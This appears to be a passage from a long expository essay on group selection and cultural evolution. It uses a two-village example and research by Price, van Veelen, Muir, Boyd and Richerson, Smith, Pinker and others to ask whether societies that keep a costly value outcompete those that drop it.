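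Price's equation can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that a habit, such as washing one's hands, adds 1 to the fitness of the person who has it and does nothing for anyone else. If 80% of one village and 20% of the other have the habit, the first village grows faster, and the equation attributes 36% of the habit's spread to selection between groups, even though living among hand-washers makes no difference to anyone's fitness. Martins and Nomura (2026) point out in *Beyond formal equivalence* that selection among individuals can create differences between groups, so the between-group term need not measure any effect of the group. Similarly, if thrifty societies grow faster than spendthrift ones, the reason may simply be that thrift benefits the individuals who practise it.

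The harder disagreement is about traits whose benefit depends on what others do. Suppose one man at the ford is useless, but two men who both keep the duty each gain 5 from fighting side by side. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that the rule then needs a second kind of relatedness, equal to *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, where *p* is the share of the population that keeps the duty. If *r* is 0.1 and the cost of keeping the duty is 1, the duty spreads only when more than about 11% of people already keep it, a threshold that the classical rule does not include.

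Defenders of Hamilton's classical rule reply that one can always calculate a *b* and a *c* that make it hold. Van Veelen agrees, but shows that the same is true of infinitely many other rules, including one that ignores social effects. When a rule leaves out something important, *b* and *c* change as the trait becomes more or less common, so they no longer describe the behaviour's effects on fitness. He concludes that biologists should ask how fitness depends on behaviour in each case, rather than whether Hamilton's rule holds. That seems right, and it applies equally to Price's equation.

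Few researchers now take an extreme position. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of group selection models, 68 of which discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent.

| Position | Studies |
|---|---|
| It depends on the case | 39 |
| Mathematically equivalent, but they explain different things | 14 |
| Equivalent, without qualification | 12 |
| Not equivalent | 3 |

One author did all the sorting, and the search covered only papers about models, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Textbooks lag behind the research. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, a 2025 review of nine undergraduate biology textbooks, treats multilevel selection and kin selection as complementary and notes that people often present them as rivals.

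The dispute over method makes little difference to whether societies that keep a value can outcompete those that drop it. Under any of the methods, a duty that burdens the people who keep it spreads only if they live mostly among others who keep it and the duty brings enough benefit to outweigh the burden.

### What happens after the first generation

The F_ST condition covers one generation at a time. The keepers gained in the first generation of the example, but they lose in the end if the same two villages simply go on growing and never re-form or die out. Repeating the calculation with a benefit of 5 gives these results:

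| Generation | Keepers upstream | Keepers downstream | Keepers overall | F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 8 | 69% | 10% | 59% | 0.19 |
| 17 | 52% | 4% | 50% | 0.03 |
| 40 | 12% | under 1% | 12% | 0.00 |

The keepers' share peaks at 59% in generation 8, when F_ST drops below the threshold of 0.2. By generation 17 the upstream village has 28 times as many people as the downstream one, but its people are still giving up the duty that helped it grow. Outgrowing such a small neighbor now adds little to the keepers' share, while free riders keep gaining inside the village. Step 6 of the claim, that the takeover must happen faster than the value decays, fails here even though the value did make the village stronger.

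If something kept F_ST at 0.36, the keepers' share would keep growing and would reach 90% after about 35 generations. This could happen if families who keep the duty left and founded villages together, or if raiders wiped out villages of droppers and settlers from villages of keepers took the land. But the groups must re-form so that keepers tend to live with keepers and droppers with droppers. If everyone along the river drew lots each generation for a place in a new village of 100, F_ST would be about 0.01, and the keepers' share would fall from the start.

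### Beetles and hens

Laboratory breeders can decide which groups die out and which found new ones. Michael Wade did this with flour beetles. He put them into groups at random, then bred one line from the smallest populations and another from the largest. The beetles bred for small populations became cannibals. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, populations averaged 20 beetles in that line and 178 in the line bred for large populations.

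Random groups differ little in their genes, so such a large response is surprising. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of breeding research, reports that selecting groups worked in this experiment but selecting individual beetles did not, and that the same was true for leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis*. This is probably because the number of beetles in a jar depends on how they treat each other, such as how many eggs they eat, and a breeder who picks beetles one at a time misses this. Wilson argues that in almost every such experiment the groups differ more than one would expect from adding up the effects of their members' genes.

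Farmers keep laying hens together in cages, where they can peck each other to death. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may be picking the bullies. In 1982 William Muir began breeding White Leghorns by group instead. He housed the daughters of each cock together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how it did. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports that yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. By then, hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone.

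The hens in a cage were sisters or half-sisters, so group selection and kin selection can both explain the result. Muir selected between groups, but a hen that spared her neighbours was also sparing birds likely to carry the same genes.

Wilson reports, in ProSocial World's instalment on group selection in the laboratory, that the biologist Charles Goodnight reviewed this kind of work in the 1990s and concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every laboratory experiment. Goodnight was Wade's student, but the beetles and hens leave little doubt that groups can respond to selection when a breeder imposes it. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small, isolated and made up of close relatives, like the mice in their haystacks, and when no survivors of a failed group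 breed in the new ones. Most biologists think this combination is rare. The last condition is especially doubtful among people, since conquerors often absorb the people they defeat.

### Fighting the people next door

In these experiments every group competes with every other for a place in the next round, and the simple F_ST condition assumes the same. A real village mostly competes with the villages nearest to it, which tend to resemble it because neighbours intermarry and successful villages send settlers only short distances.

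*The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) models competition within and between groups arranged in a ring. Inside each group, cooperators reproduce less than free riders. Groups with more cooperators are more likely to copy themselves whole, and each copy replaces another group. Occasionally, two individuals from adjacent groups swap places. In one version of the model, the copy replaces a neighbouring group. In the other, it is equally likely to replace any group.

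Cooperation needs a larger benefit when expanding groups replace only their neighbours than when they can replace any group. A cooperative group is then usually next to other cooperative groups, so when it expands it often replaces a group much like itself, and cooperators as a whole gain nothing. With many groups, the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs is proportional to (1 − *r*₀)/*r*₀ when any group can replace any other, where *r*₀ is the relatedness within a group. When groups replace only their neighbours, the denominator becomes *r*₀ − *r*₁, where *r*₁ is the relatedness between adjacent groups. If people are half as closely related to those in the next village as to those in their own, the benefit must be twice as large, everything else being equal.

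Local competition also tends to raise *r*₀ somewhat, which partly offsets this. But Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that when selection is weak and there are more than three groups, the threshold is still higher under local competition. Their simulations suggest the same is true when selection is stronger. The difference disappears if nobody migrates, because every group is then uniform nearly all the time.

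Their examples of local conflict include the Shilluk of the upper Nile, whose settlements form a line along the west bank and usually feud with their direct neighbours. They think peoples whose groups compete equally with all the others would be much harder to find. Measuring F_ST and applying the simple condition therefore tends to make group selection look easier than it is.

The river example therefore favours the keepers, because the two banks differ sharply and face each other. If the duty instead fades gradually from one village to the next over fifty miles, each village fights neighbours who are nearly as dutiful as itself, and the keepers' advantage seldom matters.

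### Customs that work best when others share them

So far the value has been a pure sacrifice: keeping the duty lowers a person's payoff by 1 whatever anyone else does. Many customs require no such sacrifice. Using the same weights and measures as one's neighbours makes trade easier, and using different ones causes trouble. Beheim and Bell show that for customs of this kind, a higher F_ST can slow the spread of the better one.

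One game in the paper's supplementary materials can be illustrated with traders on a river who use either old or new weights. Two traders who both use the new weights earn 6 each, and two who both use the old weights earn 5 each. When their weights differ, the trader with the new weights earns 4 and the other earns nothing. A society does better if it adopts the new weights, and half the traders already use them.

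- If everyone trades with everyone, those with the new weights earn 5 on average and those with the old weights earn 2.5. The new weights are ahead by 2.5.
- If the two kinds of trader live apart and deal only with their own kind, they earn 6 and 5. The new weights are ahead by only 1.

Separation protects the old weights, because the people who use them never lose out by meeting someone who uses the new ones. But it can help the new weights, which are the better custom, while they are rare. When fewer than one trader in seven uses them, the new weights lose out if everyone mixes, since someone who adopts them alone earns 4 instead of 5. They then need a village of their own to get started. Separation helps the new weights until two traders in seven use them, and slows them down after that.

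Hunting stags together is a case in between. Suppose a hunter who goes after a stag gets 5 if his partner does the same and nothing otherwise, while a hunter who goes after hares always gets 3. Stag hunting spreads by itself once more than 60% of people do it. Below that, it needs a high enough F_ST, which must exceed 0.2 if half the population hunts stags and about 0.6 if hardly anyone does. A higher F_ST always helps, but the amount required depends on how common the custom already is, unlike for a pure sacrifice.

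Some customs work best when people in a group differ. Beheim and Bell cite the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need a harpooner, a helmsman and a bailer at sea, and a sailmaker, a carpenter and a blacksmith on shore. If each village had only one of these skills, F_ST would be at its maximum, but no village could hunt whales.

People who argue that a society must keep a value usually assume that the value requires sacrifice, which may be fair for courage in battle. Honest dealing could be more like a shared standard of weights, at least where people shun cheats, and mixing with other groups might then spread it faster than staying apart. Beheim and Bell therefore advise researchers who measure F_ST for a custom to report how common it is and how people's payoffs depend on one another, because the same F_ST can mean strong selection for one custom and weak selection for another.

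## Can a society hold on to a value despite free riders and migrants?

In the example of the two villages, free riders gained ground because they left more descendants, who behaved as they did. Subversion from within can also affect learned values, since neighbours may copy a north-banker who stays in bed through a raid and comes to no harm. How far free riding spreads depends on whom people copy and what happens to those who break the rules.

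The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson have built many of the models of how a society could stay different from its neighbours despite free riders and migrants.

### Copying the majority

In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call learning conformist when a young person is more likely to pick up a common habit than they would be by copying an adult at random. If three in four adults have a habit, random copying gives a young person a three in four chance of picking it up, so the share of people with the habit stays the same. With conformist learning, the chance is higher than three in four.

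Suppose each young person on the river watches three adults and does what most of them do. If 80% of adults on the north bank keep the duty to defend, 90% of the next generation will keep it, and 97% of the one after. If 20% of adults on the south bank keep it, the share falls to 10% and then 3%.

Copying the majority can also preserve a difference between groups despite migration. Suppose everyone in the north keeps the duty, nobody in the south does, and one adult in ten moves from each side to the other every generation. If young people each copy one adult at random, after ten generations 55% of northerners and 45% of southerners keep the duty. If they instead follow the majority among three adults, the shares settle at 94% and 6%.

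Conformism can preserve a duty even when shirkers do somewhat better, as long as the tendency to copy the majority is stronger than the temptation to shirk. Boyd and colleagues argue that natural selection could favour conformist learning where conditions vary, because the most common behaviour tends to be the best adapted. But conformism would preserve shirking just as firmly in a group where most people already shirk.

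### Copying the admired

Young people may instead copy someone they look up to, such as a famous captain of the guard. Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008), in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, calculate how alike this makes the members of a group, measured as relatedness. If each person learns from one shared teacher with probability *t*, and otherwise from a random member, relatedness in a very large group is *t*². When half the people learn from the teacher, relatedness is 0.25 however large the group is, compared with about 0.01 in villages of 100 that form at random.

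Altruism can then spread in groups of any size, but its benefit must still be much larger than its cost. If *t* is one half and one in ten young people moves away, the benefit must be about 17 times the cost, because the extra children of a helpful village mostly compete with one another for places at home.

Boyd and colleagues doubt that influence is so concentrated in practice. In a Fijian village of 210 people, Joseph Henrich and a colleague asked a sample of villagers whom they would go to for advice on fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Some people were much more popular than others, but two villagers had only about a 3% to 5% chance of learning from the same person. Prestige can also weaken a value. If the captain takes up trade and starts to joke about the old duty, the people who learned it from him may drop it together.

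### Punishing shirkers, and those who let them off

A large enough fine for shirking makes it in a man's own interest to fight, but someone has to collect the fine and risk a quarrel. A man who fights but never helps collect fines gets the same protection without that risk. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. If such men become common, the fines stop and men start shirking again.

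In 1992 Boyd and Richerson showed that the problem goes away if people also punish those who fail to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people do this, and notes that another of Boyd and Richerson's models sustained substantial cooperation without that assumption.

If people do punish in this way, they can keep any norm in place. Boyd and Richerson write, in a passage Smith quotes, "It is irrelevant whether *X* benefits the group or is socially destructive." Suppose the north bank required every household to burn a tenth of its grain each spring, and fined anyone who refused or who let a refuser off. Each household would burn its grain to avoid the fine, and everyone would be poorer. A south bank that fined people for carrying spears could stay defenceless for just as long.

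Punishment therefore supports step 2 of the claim, that the difference between keepers and droppers lasts. But it does so for every value, good or bad, so a norm's long survival is poor evidence that it is useful unless something has eliminated harmful norms.

### Competition between stable norms

Boyd and Richerson think that competition between groups eliminates some equilibria, which are states of society where nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. This competition between groups that have settled into different equilibria is called equilibrium selection.

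Suppose that on the north bank turning out costs a man 1 and staying home costs him 3 in fines. On the south bank nobody turns out, and a lone volunteer would only get himself killed. No one on either bank has a reason to change. The objection of the 1960s depends on free riders doing better than their neighbours, but on this north bank they do worse. A migrant from the south who stays home pays fines until he learns the local custom. Competition between the banks therefore does not have to spread the value faster than free riders and migrants erode it, which makes step 6 of the claim much easier to satisfy.

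The argument depends on people learning quickly. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two possible norms, each more beneficial wherever it was common. Half the groups started with one norm and half with the other, and people looked outside their group 2% of the time. When people were slow to copy those who were doing better, relatedness within groups, which is roughly F_ST in groups of this size, fell to about 0.2. When they copied readily, it stayed at about 0.8. Larger groups were less distinct from each other if people learned slowly, but group size made no difference if they learned quickly.

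The boundary between Romance and Germanic languages still lies roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, despite massive movement across it, and the peoples on either side have different norms. Boyd and colleagues cite this as an example of cultural persistence. They think newcomers, and especially their children, adopt local speech and manners so that others will understand and approve of them.

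Quick learning also prevents a good norm from spreading to other groups. In the simulation, a better norm that was common in only one group stayed there, because anyone who tried it elsewhere did badly and gave it up. When the researchers made groups without the norm more likely to die out, and let settlers from a single surviving group take over the empty land, it spread from one group to others over 500 simulated years, in groups of 1,000.

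A norm must also first become common somewhere. Boyd and colleagues suggest that this can happen by chance, because an admired person holds the norm, or through a shock. In one of their examples, the weather changes around a lakeside village, and the low-status fishermen, who happen to cooperate with each other, become the main providers of food. Others copy their fishing and pick up their cooperative habits too. In another, defeat in 1945 seems to have turned Japan from a militaristic morality to a more pacifist one. A shock could presumably also make a society drop a value it had enforced for centuries.

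### A simulation with war and punishment

In 2003 Boyd and Richerson, with the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, published a simulation that combined punishment, copying and war. *Model 11*, an online programming tutorial, rebuilds it step by step. The simulation has 128 groups and three kinds of people. Defectors never contribute to the group, cooperators contribute, and punishers contribute and punish those who do not. One group starts with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors.

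Everyone begins each round with a payoff of 1, and the round then has five stages.

1. Cooperators and punishers each pay 0.2 to contribute, although 2% of the time they fail to do so by mistake.
2. In a group of *n* people, each punisher takes 0.8/*n* from every member who did not contribute, and pays 0.2/*n* each time.
3. Each person compares payoffs with someone else, who belongs to another group 1% of the time. If the other person has payoff *W* and the learner has *V*, the learner copies them with probability *W*/(*W* + *V*).
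4. The groups pair off at random, and each pair has a 1.5% chance of fighting. If *d* is each group's share of defectors, group 1 wins with probability ½ + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2. A copy of the winning group replaces the loser.
5. Each person has a 1% chance of switching to another kind of behaviour.

Contributions benefit the group only by helping it win fights, so they resemble the duty to help fight off raiders. The tutorial's results below each come from a single run of 2,000 rounds and are averaged over the second half.

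| Setting | Share who cooperate or punish |
|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 84% |
| Groups of 32 | 70% |
| Groups of 32, no punishment | 10% |
| Groups of 32, no fighting between groups | 16% |
| Groups of 32, 5% of comparisons with outsiders | 42% |

Boyd and his co-authors averaged ten runs for each setting and tried groups of up to 256. *Model 11* reports the same general pattern, in which cooperation declines as groups grow and rises as fighting becomes more frequent. At the highest rate of conflict, twice the standard one, cooperation survives even in large groups.

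A simple calculation shows why punishment and fighting are both necessary. Without punishers, a defector has a payoff of 1 against a cooperator's 0.8, and copying alone would raise defectors from 1% to 99% of a large group in about 80 rounds. War is too slow to prevent this, because a group fights only about once every 67 rounds, and the less cooperative group wins about half the fights between nearly evenly matched groups. But once punishers make up more than a quarter of a group, a defector does worse than a cooperator.

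Punishers still do slightly worse than cooperators who don't punish. But when almost everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish, so the difference is only about 0.004 per round. Leaving aside random switches, non-punishers would need more than 3,000 rounds to take over, which leaves plenty of time for war to eliminate lax groups. Without war, nothing offsets the punishers' small disadvantage.

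Lehmann and colleagues objected that punishment could evolve only if the same people inherited both punishing and cooperating. Boyd and colleagues answered with a version of their model in which people could copy the two habits from different neighbours. In groups of 128 with quick learning, about 90% cooperated and 40% punished. With slow learning, about 30% cooperated and hardly anyone punished, although that run also had a tenth as many conflicts.

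Two features of the simulation favour groups that keep the value. A losing group becomes an exact copy of the winner, so the simulation assumes step 5, that the value travels with the winner. Groups also fight opponents from anywhere, while real villages mostly fight their neighbours. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* says cultural group selection explains why groups would be more alike in behaviour than in their genes. But it adds that the cancellation effect, which Akdeniz and van Veelen found when groups compete with similar neighbours, also makes costly cooperation harder to evolve under cultural group selection.

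### Copying the neighbours, or moving in with them

A norm can also spread without any group dying out. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) reports that this can happen quickly and lets beneficial norms from different places combine. If a norm makes people in one village visibly better off, some people in neighbouring villages copy them. Once enough people in a neighbouring village have adopted the norm, individuals there are better off following it too, and it spreads through that village and on to the next.

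The process works only if people look mainly to a few neighbouring groups. If they look equally to everyone, one successful village among hundreds has too little influence to bring any other village past the point where following the norm becomes advantageous.

*Boyd and Richerson's group selection* (Collins, 2012) describes their example of drinking. Drinking harms people in the long run, but some drink anyway because they care mostly about the present. Puritans' disapproval makes drinking less attractive, so puritan groups are better off than tolerant ones. Puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, so an isolated group tends to become entirely one or the other. When groups mix, people copy the most successful outsiders, and puritan norms may spread.

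Collins doubts that this is group selection, since the norm seems to spread inside the new group because it benefits those who adopt it. He seems right that individual advantage explains much of the spread. Either way, the people who had dropped the norm take it up without having been outcompeted.

People can also move to the better-off society. Boyd and Richerson's 2009 model found that if newcomers adapt to local ways fast enough to keep the societies different, the ways of life that attract migrants become the most common but never eliminate the others. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* simulates a case where newcomers keep their old habits. People move to wherever life is better, and a wholly cooperative population is surrounded by defectors, who move in until no cooperation is left. The decline is fast at first, then slows as the place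 becomes less attractive. A safe north bank would attract southerners in the same way, and would need fines or strong conformism to turn them into defenders.

### When copying works against altruism

Copying people who are better off can also make it harder for altruism to evolve than it would be under genetic inheritance. Lehmann and colleagues examined help that never benefits the helper, in groups whose members copy people with higher payoffs. Helping raises the neighbours' payoffs relative to the helper's, so others become more likely to copy the neighbours instead.

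With genes, a thriving group sends out emigrants, which relieves the competition at home. But when an outsider copies an idea, nobody leaves the group, so the competition there is as intense as before. In a model where ideas spread by copying, selection can even favour harming one's neighbours. In groups of ten, where people compare themselves with an outsider one time in ten, a harmful habit spreads if it harms the person who has it less than about 5% as much as it harms the others. In groups of 100, the limit is about 0.5%.

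Boyd and Richerson reached a more hopeful result in 2002 because they studied a different kind of norm, one that benefits the individual once enough neighbours hold it. Lehmann and colleagues accept that result and say their own model is consistent with it, but they object to the broader idea that culture makes a species more altruistic. Boyd and colleagues reply that they never claimed every kind of cultural learning does so, and that real learning is fast enough to keep groups distinct. This leaves little hope that a duty will survive without fines or shame to enforce it, unless people follow a majority or a teacher against their own interest.

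### What people do in experiments

In a 2020 review, Smith asks whether people learn and punish as these models require. He separates three versions of cultural group selection that researchers often treat as one.

| Smith's name | What keeps groups different | Does the value cost those who keep it? | If groups stopped competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maladaptive | Blind copying, such as conformism | Yes | The value would last |
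| Normative | Punishment of norm-breakers | No, because shirking costs more | The value would last |
| Mechanism-neutral | Left open | Yes, compared with neighbours who shirk | Costly institutions would probably become simpler and cheaper |

Smith finds little support for the maladaptive version. In economic games where players can watch one another, they tend to copy the top earners, who are usually the most selfish, so copying often reduces cooperation. Boyd and colleagues cite experiments that found conformist learning, but Smith argues that it seldom appears where cooperating is costly, which is where the theory needs it. He also notes that researchers have hardly tested whether adults learn to cooperate from prestigious people.

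The normative version does better, but its distinctive prediction is that people will punish others simply for breaking a norm. Players sometimes pay to punish a stranger they will never meet again. When they meet repeatedly, though, punishing tends to raise their own earnings, because others then cooperate more, and can earn them a reputation for being trustworthy. In experiments that tested the two explanations against each other, people punished selectively, where they could expect better treatment in return. On the north bank, this would mean people fine the shirkers they have to live with but not a stranger who is leaving tomorrow.

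Real norms also vary less than the theory suggests. If punishment can preserve any norm, different societies should have settled on very different ones, including many harmful ones. But a survey of 60 cultures found very similar ideas of what is moral, among them helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and being brave. Smith concedes that groups with destructive norms may already have disappeared, which would make this uniformity a result of equilibrium selection. The survey therefore cannot decide between the two accounts.

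According to the mechanism-neutral version, rivalry keeps costly institutions going. If drilling helped the north bank defeat every rival, the north bank would then have no reason to continue, and the duty could fade.

### People who rewrite their own rules

Smith prefers an account in which people notice that their group is working badly and change its rules. Changing the rules also solves the second-order free-rider problem without requiring anyone to punish those who fail to punish cheats. Many communities that share a resource let those who catch a cheat keep the fine, so they gain from enforcing the rules. In others, people with a bad reputation lose business or help.

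Smith's main example is Alanya, a fishing village in Turkey that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described in 1990. In the 1970s its fishermen were overfishing. After about a decade of trial and error, the village settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch and punish quickly. Smith argues that the village did this without conformism, competition with other villages, or copying a more successful group. Ostrom found a similar case in California, where groundwater users agreed on limits without competing with anyone. Surrounding districts later borrowed their rules, which could count as cultural group selection.

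Other evidence suggests that cooperative habits are more flexible than the models of stable norms imply. Foragers from the same ethnic group differ in how much they cooperate, often according to local conditions, and their habits can change within a generation.

A few villages and water districts cannot show how often people succeed in this. Smith admits that large cooperative projects often fail, and communities that tried and gave up may leave less of a record. But the cases do show that a society can restore a dropped practice without a rival defeating it. After a bad raid, the southerners could meet, draw up a new muster roll and let whoever reports an absentee keep the fine. The raid would be the only part competition played in the recovery.

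People who can restore a duty can also choose to abandon one. If north-bankers decide that mercenaries are cheaper, they may repeal the muster at a meeting, so step 2 is less secure than fines alone would make it.

Recovery is also more likely for some values than for others. The fishermen of Alanya could all see that the catch was shrinking, and better rules made each of them better off. Southerners who want safety have a similar reason to bring back the muster, but not to care about their neighbours as their grandparents did. And Alanya took about ten years to find rules that worked, a long time for a village that is raided every autumn.

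## Is competition between cultures natural selection at all?

The fishermen of Alanya worked out better rules on purpose, and we don't need a theory of natural selection to explain why they kept them. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the same is true of most of what people call group selection among human societies. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), he argued that the term adds little to what people have always called history. The online magazine Edge published the essay with about twenty replies, many from scientists who disagreed.

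### What Pinker thinks is missing

In Pinker's view, natural selection matters because it explains how living things can look designed without a designer. Things that copy themselves multiply until they compete for limited resources. Some copies contain random errors, and those that help copying accumulate over many generations. If someone made the changes knowing what was needed, that person would be the source of the design, and selection would have nothing to explain. If the sorting happened only once, ordinary cause and effect would explain the result, as when a river wears away soft rock and leaves hard rock standing.

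Pinker accepts that groups could evolve by natural selection, but only if they split into daughter groups that inherited their traits, apart from random changes, and those daughters competed with other groups. Boyd and Richerson's simulation of war and punishment works much like this, since a copy of the winning group replaces the loser. Pinker says that real societies do not work this way.

One reason for doubt is that people judge a society's success by its size, wealth, power or territory, not by how many copies of it exist. People call monotheistic religions more successful than polytheistic ones because they have more followers, land and influence. They don't mean that monotheistic religions split more often and so make up most of the thousands of belief systems on earth.

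New customs are not random either, because conquerors, leaders and reformers think up laws and tactics for a purpose, often to beat a rival.

When societies compete, the winner is usually a society itself rather than a line of its descendants. Rome took over most of the ancient world, but it did not leave slightly altered daughter empires that came to outnumber all the others.

Pinker concludes that "group selection" among societies is a loose metaphor, like saying that touch-tone phones replaced dial phones through "telephone selection". He accepts that some societies expand because they have lethal weapons, stable government or strong loyalties, but says historians already knew that.

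### Sacrifice and coercion

People also use group selection to explain why individuals risk their lives for others. Pinker rejects this for the reasons biologists gave in the 1960s, and proposes a test. If competition between groups had bred self-sacrifice into humans, they should sacrifice themselves spontaneously and without pay, as a bee does when it stings. If selection instead favoured people who look after themselves and their kin, most people who go to certain death should do so because others forced, paid or deceived them.

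He thinks history fits the second prediction. In tribal warfare, pitched battles are noisy but kill few people, and most killing happens in ambushes that carry little risk for the attackers. Men tend to desert or hang back unless others shame or punish them. Until the sixteenth century, European states tended to fill their armies with mercenaries, thugs and pardoned criminals. In the First World War, some soldiers had orders to shoot comrades who failed to advance. He argues that soldiers who die willingly usually do so for the few men beside them, whom they think of as brothers.

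He therefore rejects the maxim that altruistic groups beat selfish groups. In his view organised groups beat selfish individuals, and powerful people often do the organising by rewarding, manipulating or forcing everyone else. This matters for step 3 of the claim, that the value itself yields power. If the north bank's 300 spears depend on the fine for absence rather than a sense of duty, the south bank could lose the sense of duty, keep the fine, and still muster 300.

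Pinker argues that when group selection is used to explain the customs of successful societies, it restates ordinary history and makes no real use of Darwin's mechanism. When it is used to explain an inborn willingness to sacrifice oneself for non-relatives, he finds it hard to see how such a trait could evolve, and he sees no evidence that humans have it.

Researchers like Boyd and Richerson can accept much of what he says about individuals, because in their main models punishment makes it in a man's interest to fight, but they cannot accept that their account of customs merely retells history.

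### What the two sides agree on

John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, mostly sided with Pinker. But in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism* (2012), Tooby also listed seven points that he guessed most or all of the participants would accept:

1. Explaining selection through its effects on genes was a real advance.
2. In mammals and similar animals, selection on individuals and their kin explains the great majority of traits.
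3. Multilevel selection is one of several consistent ways of representing theories, and its models of group selection are equivalent to one family of kin selection models.
4. A trait can help both the individual and the group, or help one at the expense of the other.
5. Humans could be far more useful to their groups than evolution has made them.
6. Some traits work only across several individuals, such as the architecture of a hive or the sharing of food among hunter-gatherers.
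7. Except through kin selection, a trait cannot evolve if it lowers the average fitness of the individuals who have it.

The biologist David Queller, who built his career on kin selection, explained the third point in a reply reprinted in *The debate about cultural selection* (2018). He thinks of the two approaches as languages that describe the same world. In his view, early group selectionists exaggerated the power of competition between groups because they had no way to weigh it against competition within groups. He accepts that modern versions have one. Dawkins was less conciliatory. Prosocial World's *Clash of Paradigms* (2012) quotes his reply, in which he calls group selection a "time-wasting, distracting impediment" to understanding.

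Agreement about genes does not settle whether the same reasoning applies to customs, which was the main subject of two other replies.

### Functions without copies

Robert Boyd and the anthropologist Sarah Mathew objected to Pinker's view that it is always a mistake to look for design in groups. Hundreds of genes, perhaps thousands, affect the shape of the human pelvis, so at the level of genes the pelvis is a group product. Yet anatomists learn a great deal by asking how its shape makes walking efficient. Conflict inside a group does not rule out such functions. Worker bees sometimes lay eggs, which other workers destroy, and termites compete too, but Boyd and Mathew point out that the cooling system of a termite mound makes sense only as something that serves the colony.

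This is a good answer to the claim that groups can never have functions, but it does not show that human societies resemble termite colonies, whose members are close relatives.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich challenged the assumption that selection requires accurate copying and random change. In 19 of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book on cultural evolution, traits vary by degrees and people can learn them with any amount of error. In some of the earliest models, people can also improve customs by insight. Researchers can use such models to study how much of a change comes from insight and how much from copying. They can also study what happens if people's judgement is usually wrong, in which case copying successful people can work better than thinking for oneself.

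Henrich seems to have the stronger argument. Purposeful design makes selection unnecessary only if the designers can foresee what will work. Both sides in a war design their armies to win, yet one of them loses. If lawgivers and generals could predict results well, rival societies would soon settle on the same customs, leaving few differences for war to select on.

Groups do not have to make copies of themselves either. In the example of the two villages, neither village split, yet the keepers' share rose by an amount that Price's equation could predict. Wood's *Animals evolve. People evolve. Can groups evolve?* describes a similar result with water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds. Omar Eldakar and his colleagues put different proportions of aggressive and docile males in connected pools. Within each pool, aggressive males mated more often. But when females were free to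 move, they gathered in pools with few aggressive males, and docile males did better overall, even though no pool gave rise to new pools.

Henrich also argues that the theory does add something to history, because it has shown researchers what to measure. Few historians would have thought to collect the figures it calls for. A model by Samuel Bowles specifies how much groups must differ genetically, how far norms must even out reproduction within them, and how deadly their wars must be for altruism to spread. Coren Apicella and her colleagues compared willingness to cooperate in 17 camps of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and according to Henrich the camps differed far more than the models of the 1970s allowed.

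The two sides also disagree about experiments in which people are generous to strangers or pay to punish them. Pinker attributes this behaviour to instincts that evolved where people could usually expect to meet again. Henrich replies that people from large market societies, who deal with strangers daily, were fairer and more willing to punish than people from the smallest societies, some of whom never punished. He thinks Pinker's explanation predicts the opposite. Tooby calls the argument baffling, since an evolved ability can produce different results in different places, as the ability to learn language does.

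Richerson and colleagues later argued that human groups do compete, that learned differences between them affect which succeed, and that perhaps no rival theory fully explains cooperation organised by rules. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) answered that, given intelligence, language and culture, it is hard to see any obvious form of cooperation left to explain.

### Losing without a Darwinian process

Even if Pinker is right that competition between cultures isn't natural selection, the south bank is no safer. Three hundred spearmen would still beat 80, so steps 1 to 4 could all be true as the history of one river. It also doesn't matter to the southerners that people measure success in land and power instead of copies, since land and power are what they stand to lose.

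If a heritable trait makes its bearers leave more copies generation after generation, we can predict that it will spread without knowing anything else about it. A single conquest doesn't allow that kind of prediction about a value. Even if a duty to defend the society made no difference, the side that kept it would win about half of its wars against an equally strong neighbour. Ten wins in ten separate wars would be much better evidence that the duty helps, since luck alone would produce that result only about once in a thousand times. But ten wars that are both similar and independent are rare in history.

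So someone who predicts that a society will lose out by dropping honesty has to make a historical case that honesty gives this society power over these rivals under present conditions, and that nothing else could replace it. Pinker's point about design makes this harder, because societies that drop a value can design things too. The southerners, for example, might dig a ditch, hire guards or find an ally.

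People who trust present norms because those norms have survived a long contest face a bigger problem. Survival counts in a norm's favor only after many rounds of competition. If Rome's rise was a single victory, its customs spread with its armies whether or not they had helped it win.

### Ideas that spread because they are catchy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Pinker's objection to the name but thought that something Darwinian does happen. In his reply, which Collins (2012) quotes in *Labelling cultural group selection*, he argued that the habit of cooperating or punishing defectors multiplies, rather than the group. He compared these habits to the bacteria in our guts, which also multiply at different rates without anyone calling it group selection.

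Dennett calls such habits memes, a word that Dawkins coined in *The Selfish Gene* for ideas, tunes and fashions that pass from mind to mind. According to Robert Aunger, Dawkins meant mainly to show that genes are not the only possible replicators. Like a gene, a successful meme gets copied accurately and often, and its copies last. It can succeed in this way whether or not it benefits the people who hold it.

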